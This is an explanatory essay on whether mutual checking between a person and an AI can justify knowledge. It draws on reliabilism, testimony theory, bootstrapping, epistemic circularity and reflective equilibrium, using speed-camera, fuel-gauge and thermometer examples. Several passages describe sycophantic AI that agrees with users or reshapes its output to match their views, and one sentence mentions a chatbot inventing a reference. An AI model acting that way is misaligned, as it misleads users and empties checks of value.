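# Whether mutual checking between human judgment and AI output can justify knowledge claims

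## What does it mean for a person and an AI to check each other?

In mutual checking, a person looks for mistakes in an AI's output, the AI looks for mistakes in the person's reasoning, and each can object to the other. Most of the AI systems used this way are large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Whether a mutual check gives anyone better reason to believe a claim is a new form of an old question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief.

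Suppose a council officer is drafting a case for more speed cameras. The town put its first cameras at the ten junctions that had the most injury crashes in the previous year. Crashes at those junctions fell from 60 in that year to 42 in the year after, a drop of 30 per cent, and the draft concludes that the cameras prevented 18 crashes. The officer asks an AI for objections to the draft, and it raises two. The first is that the drop is 43 per cent, not 30. The second is that the council picked those junctions just after a bad year, and places picked that way tend to have a better year next whether or not anyone installs a camera (statisticians call this regression to the mean). The officer redoes the division, gets 30 per cent again, and sees that the AI divided by 42 instead of 60, so she rejects the first objection. She can't answer the second, so she reports the fall in crashes but drops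 the claim about what caused it.

### What counts as a check

A check is a procedure whose result could have gone against the claim. The officer's division was a check because it could have come out at 43. Asking an AI prone to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right) to confirm that the draft was sound would not have been a check, because she would have got the same yes for a bad draft as for a good one. An AI that finds fault with every draft doesn't provide a check either. Robert Nozick proposed a related condition for knowledge, called sensitivity, in 1981. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) states it roughly as the condition that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Real checks meet a condition like this only to a degree, so their value depends on how much more often they pass true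 claims than false ones.

The officer checked the division by redoing it. This method works best when the second attempt starts fresh, and it misses any mistake that both attempts share. The AI found its point about the junctions by inspecting the reasoning. It took the two crash counts as given and tested the step from them to the conclusion. Inspection can reveal a flaw that no amount of recounting would, but it leaves the counts of 60 and 42 untested and may miss a bad argument that reads smoothly.

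Neither party compared anything with an outside outcome. If the draft had predicted next year's crashes at those junctions, next year's count would supply the ground truth, the correct answer as settled by something other than the two parties. Such a comparison is hard to dispute, but it is often unavailable because the outcome comes late or because the claim (that a policy is fair, for example) has no outcome to wait for. Mechanical tests, such as a spreadsheet formula or a program that verifies a proof line by line, are also possible, and they run the same way no matter who uses them. A spreadsheet would have immediately settled the choice between 30 and 43. It would also have shown no error in the original draft, because nobody had entered the causal claim into a cell.

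### What a passed check might justify

The officer now has more reason to believe that crashes fell by 30 per cent, but she has learned little about the AI's reliability. Reliability is the share of correct answers that a source gives on a stated kind of question. She has seen only two answers in one afternoon, one right and one wrong, on quite different kinds of question. An AI that gets a percentage wrong may still be good at spotting badly chosen samples. If she then scores the AI by her own judgment while relying on the AI to correct that judgment, she also faces the charge of circularity.

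An exchange with an AI can give the officer good reason to believe a claim but give almost no reason to a councillor who wasn't there and reads only the finished draft, with a note that she "checked it with AI". Whether he should accept the joint result depends on which steps anyone tested, whether the AI could have objected to them, and what the officer did with the objections, none of which is in the note.

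### Justification, knowledge and defeaters

A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. A traveller can reasonably believe the departure time on a station's board even when the board is wrong. Philosophers long treated knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. In one of them, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a man has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The man's belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge. Likewise, a claim that two parties have checked can be true for reasons unrelated to the checking.

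Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Good eyesight justifies the belief that a bus is coming, but wishful thinking does not. Alvin Goldman gave the view its standard form in 1979. He held that the process need not be perfect but must produce true beliefs well over half the time, and he left the exact threshold vague. He added a separate rule for inference, that reasoning justifies a conclusion only if the premises are already justified. An AI that finds every step of an argument valid has therefore checked only the reasoning, and the premises still need their own justification. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still ranks reliabilism among the leading theories, in part because it explains how justification is connected to truth.

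Internalists instead require the believer to have good enough reasons available to reflection, as a juror does when she can point to the evidence that convinced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* takes this version of the requirement from Laurence BonJour. His best-known case against reliabilism involves Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. He seems unjustified in holding this belief, even though it comes from a reliable process.

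An AI that gets nearly everything right in some field can take the place of clairvoyance in this example. If its user has heard nothing about its record, the beliefs the user forms from its output are justified according to simple reliabilism but not according to internalism. Goldman later replied to cases like Norman's that people keep mental lists of methods they have seen succeed or fail, and call a belief justified when its source resembles a method on the list of successes. This explains how people use the word "justified", but it is less clear that it tells the user what to do.

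Mutual checking offers something to both externalists and internalists. It may raise the share of accepted claims that are true, which matters to externalists, and it leaves objections and answers that the person can examine, which matters to internalists. An exchange may still produce a page of reasons without improving accuracy. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) combines internalist and externalist ideas in a theory of how justification spreads across groups of people, which is the form of the problem that the councillor faces.

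A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief had. *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who reaches for the bowl marked "sugar", tastes the coffee and finds that the bowl held salt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two main kinds of defeater by how they work.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her there are no sheep there.
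- An undercutting defeater takes away the support for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. A visitor to a factory sees red widgets on the assembly line and learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red.

The AI's objection about the percentage would have been a rebutting defeater if the officer's own arithmetic had not defeated it. The objection about the junctions is an undercutting defeater, because it removes her reason for thinking the cameras prevented 18 crashes. They may well have prevented that many, and she would be making another mistake if she took the objection to show that cameras do nothing.

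Some philosophers think that whether a person knows something also depends on facts the person is unaware of. In Goldman's example, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. He is justified in believing that it is a barn, but he does not know it, because he would have been fooled if he had looked at almost any of the others. A person whose AI happens to correctly answer a question of a kind it usually gets wrong is in much the same position.

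### Testimony or instrument reading?

How much an AI's answer needs checking depends partly on whether it counts as testimony, an instrument reading, or something else. Philosophers use "testimony" for learning something because somebody said it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that AI output does not qualify, since on the usual accounts a testifier intends to tell the hearer something, is responsible for its truth, and can be trusted in the full sense that people reserve for one another. Freiman does not think the output is an instrument reading either. Theories of instruments were developed for devices like fuel gauges and indicator lights, so they cover the reliability of the device and the eyesight of its reader, but offer little help in assessing the content of a sentence. He proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs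 that come from a non-human source and have content in ordinary language. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) points out that Freiman gives no conditions for when such beliefs are justified, so the category does not help someone checking an AI's answer decide what to check.

If we still treat the output as testimony, the duty to check it depends on a much older dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lays out. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The officer would therefore need to have seen how the AI does on questions like hers, not just have read that it does well. Non-reductionists give the hearer a presumptive right to believe what she hears as long as she has no undefeated defeater, and some add that she must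 watch for one. Their critics reply that this permits gullibility, for instance towards an anonymous blogger whose reliability the reader knows nothing about.

The presumption looks even weaker for AI. Thomas Reid defended it in the eighteenth century by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Neither claim can be extended to a language model without further argument. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the artifacts of testimony but not the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources, their provenance, or defeaters. If that is right, an answer can sound like careful testimony while lacking the details that would have made a careful listener doubt it.

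If a person treats an AI's output as an instrument reading, their duty is to check that the AI is reliable rather than to check each answer. On Ernest Sosa's account, the instrument must actually be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or the word of others. Someone who has tested a thermometer does not test every reading. This takes much less work than checking each sentence, provided that the AI continues to behave as it has so far.

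Iizuka proposes asking what the recipient does with the output instead of what the AI is. A recipient who takes the output at face value regards the AI as a testifier, while one who uses it as a clue to something else regards the AI as an instrument. People occasionally treat each other as instruments in this sense. In an often-told story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks and concluded that it was time to sell.

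For someone who takes output at face value, what counts is the AI's reliability and her own ability to filter. Iizuka offers a deliberately simple model. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI's statement is true, and let $b$ be the probability that the recipient judges it correctly, accepting it if true and ignoring it if false. By Bayes' theorem the probability that an accepted statement is true is

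$$P(T \mid B) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $T$ stands for the statement's being true and $B$ for the recipient's believing it. Take an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time and a recipient who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 statements, 60 are true and she accepts 54 of them; 40 are false and she accepts 4. So 54 of the 58 statements she believes are true, about 93 per cent, at the price of six truths thrown away. If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, $b$ is 0.5 and the figure drops back to 60 per cent, exactly what she would have got by believing everything.

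The weak point is $b$. Iizuka grants that a real filter responds to signs correlated with truth, and that nobody yet knew whether the signs people use on each other work on AI output. Users who unconsciously treat the program as a person may apply the wrong filter. The model also gives $b$ the same value for true and false statements, but a filter that readily accepts true statements may be poor at rejecting fluent false ones.

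Using output without taking it at face value requires knowing how it tends to err. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast can tell you the time if you know about the error, but a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. Iizuka therefore replaces reliability with stability, meaning that the output depends in a constant way on how things are. The recipient must also have proper grounds for believing that the output is stable, and a dependable way of forming a belief from it. His example is translating philosophy into Japanese with ChatGPT in 2023. The program often rendered the technical term "defeat" as *haiboku*, which means losing, where philosophers write *sokyaku*. A user who had noticed this habit could swap the word back. The officer does something similar if she recognises that 43 per cent results from dividing by the wrong year, since the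 figure then confirms her difference of 18.

So on the testifier view, the person vets the AI's claims, while on the instrument view, she learns the AI's habits and relearns them whenever the company changes the model. Sycophancy is a particular problem for the instrument view. A thermometer that drifted towards the number its owner hoped for would fail the test of stability, and its owner would be the person least likely to notice.

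### Relying on something that has no beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models do not make judgments at all. In their description, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (often a word or part of one), picks one, and repeats. Nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They conclude that the model forms no beliefs, so it has none to revise, and that it is not reporting doubt when it writes "I'm not sure". They use the term Epistemia for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, giving the user the feeling of knowing without the work of judging. They think more accurate models would not fix this, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

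A thermometer forms no beliefs either, but people check thermometers and rely on them every day. In 1973, David Armstrong modelled knowledge on the thermometer, arguing that a belief should indicate the truth as dependably as a good thermometer indicates the temperature. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) reply similarly, using telescopes, databases and statistical procedures as examples. None of these understands anything, yet each is indispensable within a practice that controls its inputs, lets people contest its results and makes someone responsible for their use. Cabitza and Colombo compare a clinician who consults a general-purpose model alone with one whose system retrieves the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, displays conflicts between sources, and makes the clinician verify and countersign each assertion before it enters the medical record. The resulting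 records would differ in standing even if both clinicians used the same underlying model.

The reply defeats the inference from "it has no beliefs" to "nobody can be justified in relying on it", but it does not show that any particular AI resembles a good thermometer. Mercury expands with heat, while a language model is connected to the world mostly through text that people wrote, plus whatever later training and retrieval tools add. People have to test how tight that connection is for a given kind of question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not really dispute this. They ask evaluators to assess the reliability of the whole pipeline that delivers an answer, and users to verify in proportion to the stakes and against independent sources. Their point about responsibility still stands. A model cannot answer for its output any more than a thermometer can, so when the councillor asks why he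 should believe the draft, the officer will have to explain.

The comparison with a thermometer also fails because people ask an AI to criticise their reasoning. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can test it in melting ice, whose temperature does not depend on the thermometer or its owner. But when an AI objects to a step in an argument, the person who asked for the objection often has only their own judgment to check it against.

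## Is it circular to test each by the other?

Most people decide how far to trust an AI by comparing its answers with answers they already accept. Some later treat the AI's agreement as a reason to trust their own judgment. A critic can object that this is circular.

1. Our reason for trusting the AI on some kind of question is that its answers have matched human judgment.
2. Our reason for trusting human judgment on that kind of question is that the AI has confirmed it.
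3. A match with human judgment supports the AI only if human judgment is reliable, and the AI's confirmation supports human judgment only if the AI is reliable.
4. An argument gives us no reason to trust a source if we must already trust that source in order to accept the premises.
5. So the matching answers give us no reason to trust either party.

Premise 2 exaggerates most people's situation. The officer drafting the case for speed cameras has years of evidence about her arithmetic from shop tills and bank statements, none of it from an AI. She has much less evidence about how well she judges arguments about causes. If the AI is the only critic she consults on those arguments, premise 2 is nearly true of her. Philosophers have argued mostly about premise 4, because it also threatens the ordinary reasons for trusting eyesight and memory.

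### Sources that vouch for themselves

In 1986 William Alston introduced the term "epistemic circularity" for supporting the reliability of a source with premises that come from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes his main example, a track-record argument for sense perception. Someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, uses perception to check how many are true, and concludes that perception is mostly reliable. Her argument is not logically circular, because "perception is reliable" is not among its premises. But if a critic kept challenging those premises, she would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception to defend them.

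Alston thought that memory, introspection and reasoning were in the same position as perception, since nobody can show that any of them is reliable without using it at some point. He also thought that such an argument can justify its conclusion. If reliabilism is true and perception is in fact reliable, then the premises are justified, and so is the conclusion. He worried that a believer in crystal balls can argue the same way, because if crystal-gazing is reliable, then its record, as checked by crystal-gazing, shows that it is. An argument that is equally available for every source doesn't help a person decide which ones to trust. It also won't persuade anyone who has doubts, so a councillor who distrusts both the officer and her AI will not be reassured to hear that they agree.

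In an example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge but has no evidence about whether it is reliable. On Monday she sees that the gauge reads "full", believes from that reading that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday she reasons the same way from a reading of "three-quarters". After some weeks the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable. According to simple reliabilism, each step is legitimate, since her eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable. Yet almost everybody thinks that she has learned nothing about the gauge. Vogel called the procedure bootstrapping and took it to refute reliabilism.

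The problem arises even without induction. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne knows in advance that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading would then "prove" that it is always right.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a quicker way to make the same mistake. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a man whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. A knave would also have said yes, and so would half of the fools. Asking a chatbot whether it is accurate is not much better. Barnett argues that Raymond and Roxanne go wrong by trusting an unvetted source about anything at all, not by asking about reliability in particular. Roxanne therefore makes her mistake on Monday, when she believes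 that the tank is full. Similarly, someone who tallies an AI's successes by its own answers has already made the mistake by trusting the first answer.

Barnett's diagnosis depends on a principle close to one that Stewart Cohen stated in 2002: a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle has to be stricter to stop Roxanne, since as it stands she could acquire both pieces of knowledge at the same moment. She must know that the gauge is reliable *before* she learns anything from it. This stricter version leads straight to a puzzle from ancient scepticism, the problem of the criterion:

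- We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

Using a new source to check the original only postpones the difficulty, because someone must first establish that the new source is reliable. People have a limited number of sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used. Developers of misinformation-detection software face this problem. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes how they need a reliable detector to know which posts are misinformation, but can't establish that a detector is reliable until they know which posts are misinformation. They could test the detector against expert consensus, but then they would have to decide which experts and which consensus to use, and that may be no easier.

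Melchior argues in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* that someone who refuses to trust any source before vetting it ends in scepticism, and that someone who allows trust without vetting must either accept Roxanne's easy knowledge or give up closure. Closure is the principle that a person who knows one thing, and knows that another follows from it, can also know the other. Most philosophers would rather accept some easy knowledge than conclude that nobody knows anything.

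That trade-off is reasonable for eyesight, which nobody can replace, but much less attractive for an AI. Sosa lets people trust their senses by default but wants them to have some basis for relying on an instrument. Melchior finds such distinctions ad hoc because they don't depend on how reliable each source is. Michael Bergmann's version seems easier to defend. He allows circular support for a source that nobody doubts or ought to doubt, but not for one that is seriously in question. Anyone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference has a serious question about its reliability. They can't answer that question with more of the chatbot's output, but they can usually check the chatbot against other things, including their own judgment.

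### What does another gauge change?

Suppose the garage fits a second fuel gauge, so that Roxanne has one on each side of the dashboard. She compares them for ten days, and they agree every time. What she has learned depends on how the garage installed the second gauge.

If Roxanne's two fuel gauges share one float, they will agree whatever the float does, so her ten comparisons test the dials and the wiring but not the float. If each gauge has its own float, she learns more from the comparisons. Had the left float stuck at three-quarters, the right needle would have dropped below the left one within a day or two. If both gauges had been giving random readings, they would hardly have matched ten times in a row. But if one mechanic adjusted both floats for the wrong size of tank, so that each gauge reads an eighth too high, the needles will still agree, and both will point to an eighth when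 the tank is empty.

Melchior discusses a similar case in which someone checks one thermometer against another and finds that they match. She seems to know that the thermometer she checked is accurate, but she doesn't know that the two aren't equally inaccurate. If the one she checked is accurate, they can't both be inaccurate, so closure fails. One could avoid this result by saying that she knew only that the thermometers matched, not that the one she checked was accurate. That seems natural, and it is also a good rule to report agreement with an AI only as agreement.

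He also argues that having two sources can't by itself be what matters. If it were, Roxanne could treat her gauge on Monday and her gauge on Tuesday as two gauges and use each to confirm the other. But both have the same float, so nearly any fault in one would also be in the other. A dipstick is a better check because it has no float or wiring.

Philosophers often say that Roxanne needed an "independent" check such as a dipstick, but Titelbaum complains that they say little about what the word means. The example of the two gauges suggests that a check is independent only for a particular fault. The right gauge, with its own float, is an independent check for sticking but not for the mechanic's mistake. Likewise, an AI might be an independent check on a person's arithmetic but not on an assumption that both picked up from the same textbooks.

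### Checks that cannot fail

What is wrong with reading one gauge over and over? Titelbaum's answer is that Roxanne could not have lost. He calls an inquiry into some claim a "no-lose investigation" when it meets three conditions:

1. Before the inquiry, the person has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows beforehand that the inquiry will not justify her in rejecting it.
3. She knows beforehand that if the claim is true, the inquiry will justify her in believing it.

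He illustrates this with a King of England who has heard, from an unreliable source, that the visiting jester Giacomo is a great seducer. The King orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, telling true ones if he has had any and inventing convincing ones if he hasn't. Giacomo talks all evening, and every word happens to be true. It would be absurd to say that the King now has good reason to believe the rumour, because he ordered the evidence himself. Someone who asks an AI for the most persuasive case for her view, and then believes the view because the case is persuasive, is doing much the same.

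Vogel had considered and rejected this diagnosis. He observed that the process by which I learn that I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I'm not, yet it is perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that consciousness fails the first condition, since a person can never investigate whether she is conscious without already having justification for believing that she is. He traces the underlying idea to Nozick's sensitivity condition and to Karl Popper's view that an observation can test a theory only if it could have refuted it.

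Other philosophers look for the fault in the reasoning. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a "No-Feedback" rule for induction in 2010. Roughly, conclusions drawn from data cannot be reused as data to give a new conclusion more support than the original data gave it. Roxanne has only a list of readings. The list alone does not make it likely that the gauge is accurate, and she can't improve it by rewriting each entry as "the gauge was right". Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that a blanket ban goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Clark Glymour had already proposed such a restriction for science in 1980, allowing researchers to use a theory in testing that theory as long as the data could still have gone against it.

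In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping is an unreliable method, since someone using it would conclude that a bad gauge is reliable as readily as a good one. Vogel objects that Roxanne's reasoning also fits narrower descriptions that make it reliable, and asks who decides which description counts. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this question in every case. For example, recognising a maple through an office window is reliable when described by the image on the eye, but unreliable when described as identifying trees from behind a solid obstruction.

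So philosophers with different theories agree that Roxanne's test was worthless, at least partly because its result was fixed. Mutual checking does not have a fixed result, and the officer could not have predicted either of the AI's objections. Suppose she tests the AI more thoroughly by taking 50 old reports, writing down which conclusions she thinks are sound, and only then asking the AI about each of them. They might agree on 48 or on 20. If they agree on 20, at least one of them is wrong about each of the other 30, and she has learned that she can't trust both, though she may still not know which one to distrust.

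This answers the part of the objection that treats mutual checking as an empty ritual, but not the problem of shared errors. In a later paper on bootstrapping, Cohen imagines a person whose colour vision is systematically wrong, so that red things always look green to her. If she tests her colour vision by looking at things, she will see no sign of the defect. A systematic fault like hers can produce perfectly consistent results, without the inconsistencies that tend to reveal random faults.

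The officer's 50 reports can therefore provide evidence of a fault that only she or only the AI has, but not of a fault they share, because a shared fault shows up as agreement. If they both took every fall in crashes after the council installed a camera as proof that the camera worked, they would agree on report after report. For detecting shared bias, she is no better off than with the single gauge. How much their agreement is worth depends on how likely they were to agree on something false, and probability theory can be used to quantify this. An outside test, such as a program that checks a proof mechanically, can expose some of their shared errors.

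### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

The objection treats trust as something that passes in full from one party to the other. In 1955 Nelson Goodman described a different kind of circle in the way people justify rules of logic. They justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and they justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference clash, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. In 1971 John Rawls applied the idea to ethics, where people revise their judgments and principles until they fit each other. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

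Suppose a head teacher wants a rule for excusing late coursework. She has decided twelve cases over the years, and she asks an AI to suggest a rule that fits them. It proposes excusing pupils who could not have prevented the delay, which fits ten of the twelve. One exception is a boy she excused even though he simply forgot. She now thinks she did so because he was charming, and she reverses her decision. The other is a girl who missed the deadline to sit with a friend in hospital. The girl could have handed the work in on time, but the head still thinks she was right to excuse her, so she has the AI add an exception for urgent duties to other people. She has revised both a judgment and the rule without first having to establish that either she or the AI was reliable.

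Rawls admitted only "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. A *narrow* equilibrium organizes these judgments under principles. A *wide* one, which Rawls preferred, also takes in rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories from other fields such as psychology and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a condition that Norman Daniels added to keep this wider support from being circular. The background theories must rest on judgments other than the ones that already support the principles. So if the AI composes a theory of fairness to match the head's twelve decisions, she should not count that theory as further support for the rule.

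Catherine Elgin extended reflective equilibrium from ethics and logic to knowledge in general. On her view, people justify whole accounts of a subject, which include observations, theories, and the standards for judging both. Any part of an account can be revised, but people should have a reason for dropping a commitment they started with. In mutual checking, "the AI is good at arithmetic" would be one more commitment that a person can revise, along with her opinion of her own arithmetic.

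All this can sound like advice to think hard and be sensible. To show that it has definite content, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. An agent has a set of commitments $C$, which began as $C_0$, and a theory $T$ made up of one or more principles. The model scores each combination by

$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C \mid C_0)$$

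where $A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ how much the theory implies from how few principles, and $F$ how faithful the current commitments are to the initial ones. The three weights add up to 1. The program holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the best commitments, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score can never fall along the way, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

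Their examples use seven sentences. Sentence $s_1$ implies $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ and rules out $s_6$, while $s_2$ implies $s_5$, $s_6$ and $s_7$ and rules out $s_4$. One agent starts with commitments to $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$, which are inconsistent because $s_2$ rules out $s_4$. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the agent gives up $s_2$ and adopts $s_1$ as its only principle. It keeps its other three commitments, and $s_1$ explains them all. The process removed the initial contradiction, which is some evidence that mutual adjustment can improve on its starting point.

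Another agent starts with $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$, $s_6$ and $s_7$, and two end states tie for the best score. One has $s_1$ as its principle, accepts $s_4$ and rejects $s_6$. The other has $s_2$ as its principle, accepts $s_6$ and rejects $s_4$. Random choices determine which one the agent reaches. Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random starting points on the same seven sentences, and 95 per cent of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. In 75 per cent of those states, the theory implied exactly the agent's commitments. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

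Critics have called reflective equilibrium a way of reshuffling prejudices. In the model, whether they are right depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. The formula also makes clear that none of its three terms measures whether a commitment is true.

### How thermometers came to correct the skin

Mutual correction clearly worked in one case from physics, the development of the thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have found out that a thermometer was accurate before there were accurate thermometers. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer give the right temperatures only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test that, an experimenter would have to plot the mercury's volume against the true temperature, which would require an accurate thermometer. This circularity is an example of the problem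 of the criterion.

People first judged temperature by touch. Anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than a bath and that a bath is hotter than snow. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had a fluid that rose and fell but no meaningful scale of degrees. People had reason to trust them because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. They could then use thermoscopes to correct touch in particular cases. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both into the same lukewarm basin, the basin feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives one reading for the basin, and it was reasonable to trust that reading over touch, which had given conflicting results.

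Thermoscopes also helped people look for fixed points for a temperature scale. If the fluid returns to the same mark whenever the instrument stands in melting ice, then melting ice probably has a steady temperature. The temperature of boiling water turned out to be less steady. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc found that water with its dissolved air removed could get well above its usual boiling point without boiling. In 1777 a Royal Society committee advised instrument makers to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

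Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air could agree at the fixed points of freezing and boiling and still disagree at other temperatures. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare the types without assuming that any of them was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass failed, differing by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers did much better. Passing did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, because they might all have been wrong together, but they could have failed the test, as mercury thermometers did.

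Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new one to correct the original. If the objection at the start of this section were sound as it stands, nobody could have learned to measure temperature. Premise 4 is too strong, because people can rely on a source provisionally, find mistakes in it, and then rely on it more selectively.

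The thermometer example only partly carries over to AI. The thermoscope and the skin responded to the same bath through quite different physical processes, and the thermoscope's reading didn't depend on how hot people thought the bath was, so the agreement between them needed an explanation. Some of a language model's agreement with people comes from their writing, and that part would be there even if they were wrong. A person and an AI who only exchange arguments also have nothing like ice or steam to check their conclusions against, at least until one of them looks something up or runs an experiment.

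### Can a coherent system float free of the world?

Beliefs can support one another without having any connection to the facts, just as a novel can be coherent without being true. Epistemologists call this the isolation objection. Richard Brandt raised it against Rawls in 1979, arguing that the firmness with which people hold a judgment does not show that it deserves their confidence.

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) reply that coherence was never meant to provide all the justification. Goodman held that coherence can increase the credibility of beliefs but cannot create it from nothing. Some commitments in the final state must therefore have credibility that doesn't depend on their fit with the rest, for instance because somebody observed or remembers something, though none needs enough of this credibility to be justified by it alone.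 Theories of perception, memory and testimony specify which commitments have this independent credibility, and those theories can also be revised.

On this reply, mutual checking requires that at least some of what the person or the AI contributes be connected to the world independently of the other. But the reply is incomplete. Beisbart and Brun acknowledge that somebody still has to show how coherence can raise weakly credible commitments to the level that justification requires, and they assume that this is possible. In response to the objection that a theory's simplicity is no sign of its truth, they also concede that reflective equilibrium provides the justification needed for understanding a subject by means of a theory, which is not the same as the justification required for knowledge. This concession considerably weakens the case that a long exchange with an AI can turn an opinion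 into knowledge.

The starting judgments may also be bad. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of reds black is "due" at roulette. Such people could adopt a principle that endorses the fallacy, which would put their principle and their judgments in equilibrium. Defenders answer that this equilibrium is narrow. Once people include probability theory as a background theory, they must reject the fallacy, and many who once found it attractive have done so. Beisbart and Brun add that no theory of justification can turn arbitrary starting points into good conclusions, and that some bad starting points never lead to an equilibrium.

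Using a theory to correct people's judgments works for the gambler's fallacy because probability theory is well established on other grounds. It works less well when the theory comes from the same people, or from a model trained on their writings, and has the same blind spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who is firmly convinced that random killing is a duty and might keep believing it however much they reflect. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium say that this person has followed the method but is still unjustified, just as a scientist might be unjustified if they followed scientific procedure but refused to give up creationism. That seems right, but it means reaching equilibrium is not enough for justification.

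There is also an easy way to reach equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun note that if nothing limited how far people could revise their commitments, they could pick any theory they liked and change all their judgments to match. A person who adopts whatever the AI proposes does this, and so does a sycophantic AI that changes its output to match whatever the person thinks. The two reach complete agreement either way, and they reach it fastest when one of them contributes nothing.

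### When there is no answer to look up

Roxanne could always check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but nobody has an independent way to check whether the head teacher's rule about late coursework is fair. Much of ethics and philosophy lacks such a check too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and some of its advocates call it the only defensible one. Critics have proposed alternatives, but choosing between them also requires weighing arguments against one's own judgments.

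In these fields different people may reach different equilibria, as the simulated agent with two best end states could. A head across town, with other pupils and another AI, might arrive at a rule that never excuses anyone. T. M. Scanlon advises people in this position to trace the disagreement to its source, which here means asking whether the two heads started from different cases, considered different principles, or resolved the same conflict in different ways. If one of them now thinks she got a step wrong, she has a reason to revise her view. If neither does, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts can accept this, since a justified belief may be false, but they can't then treat equilibrium as proof that someone has found those facts.

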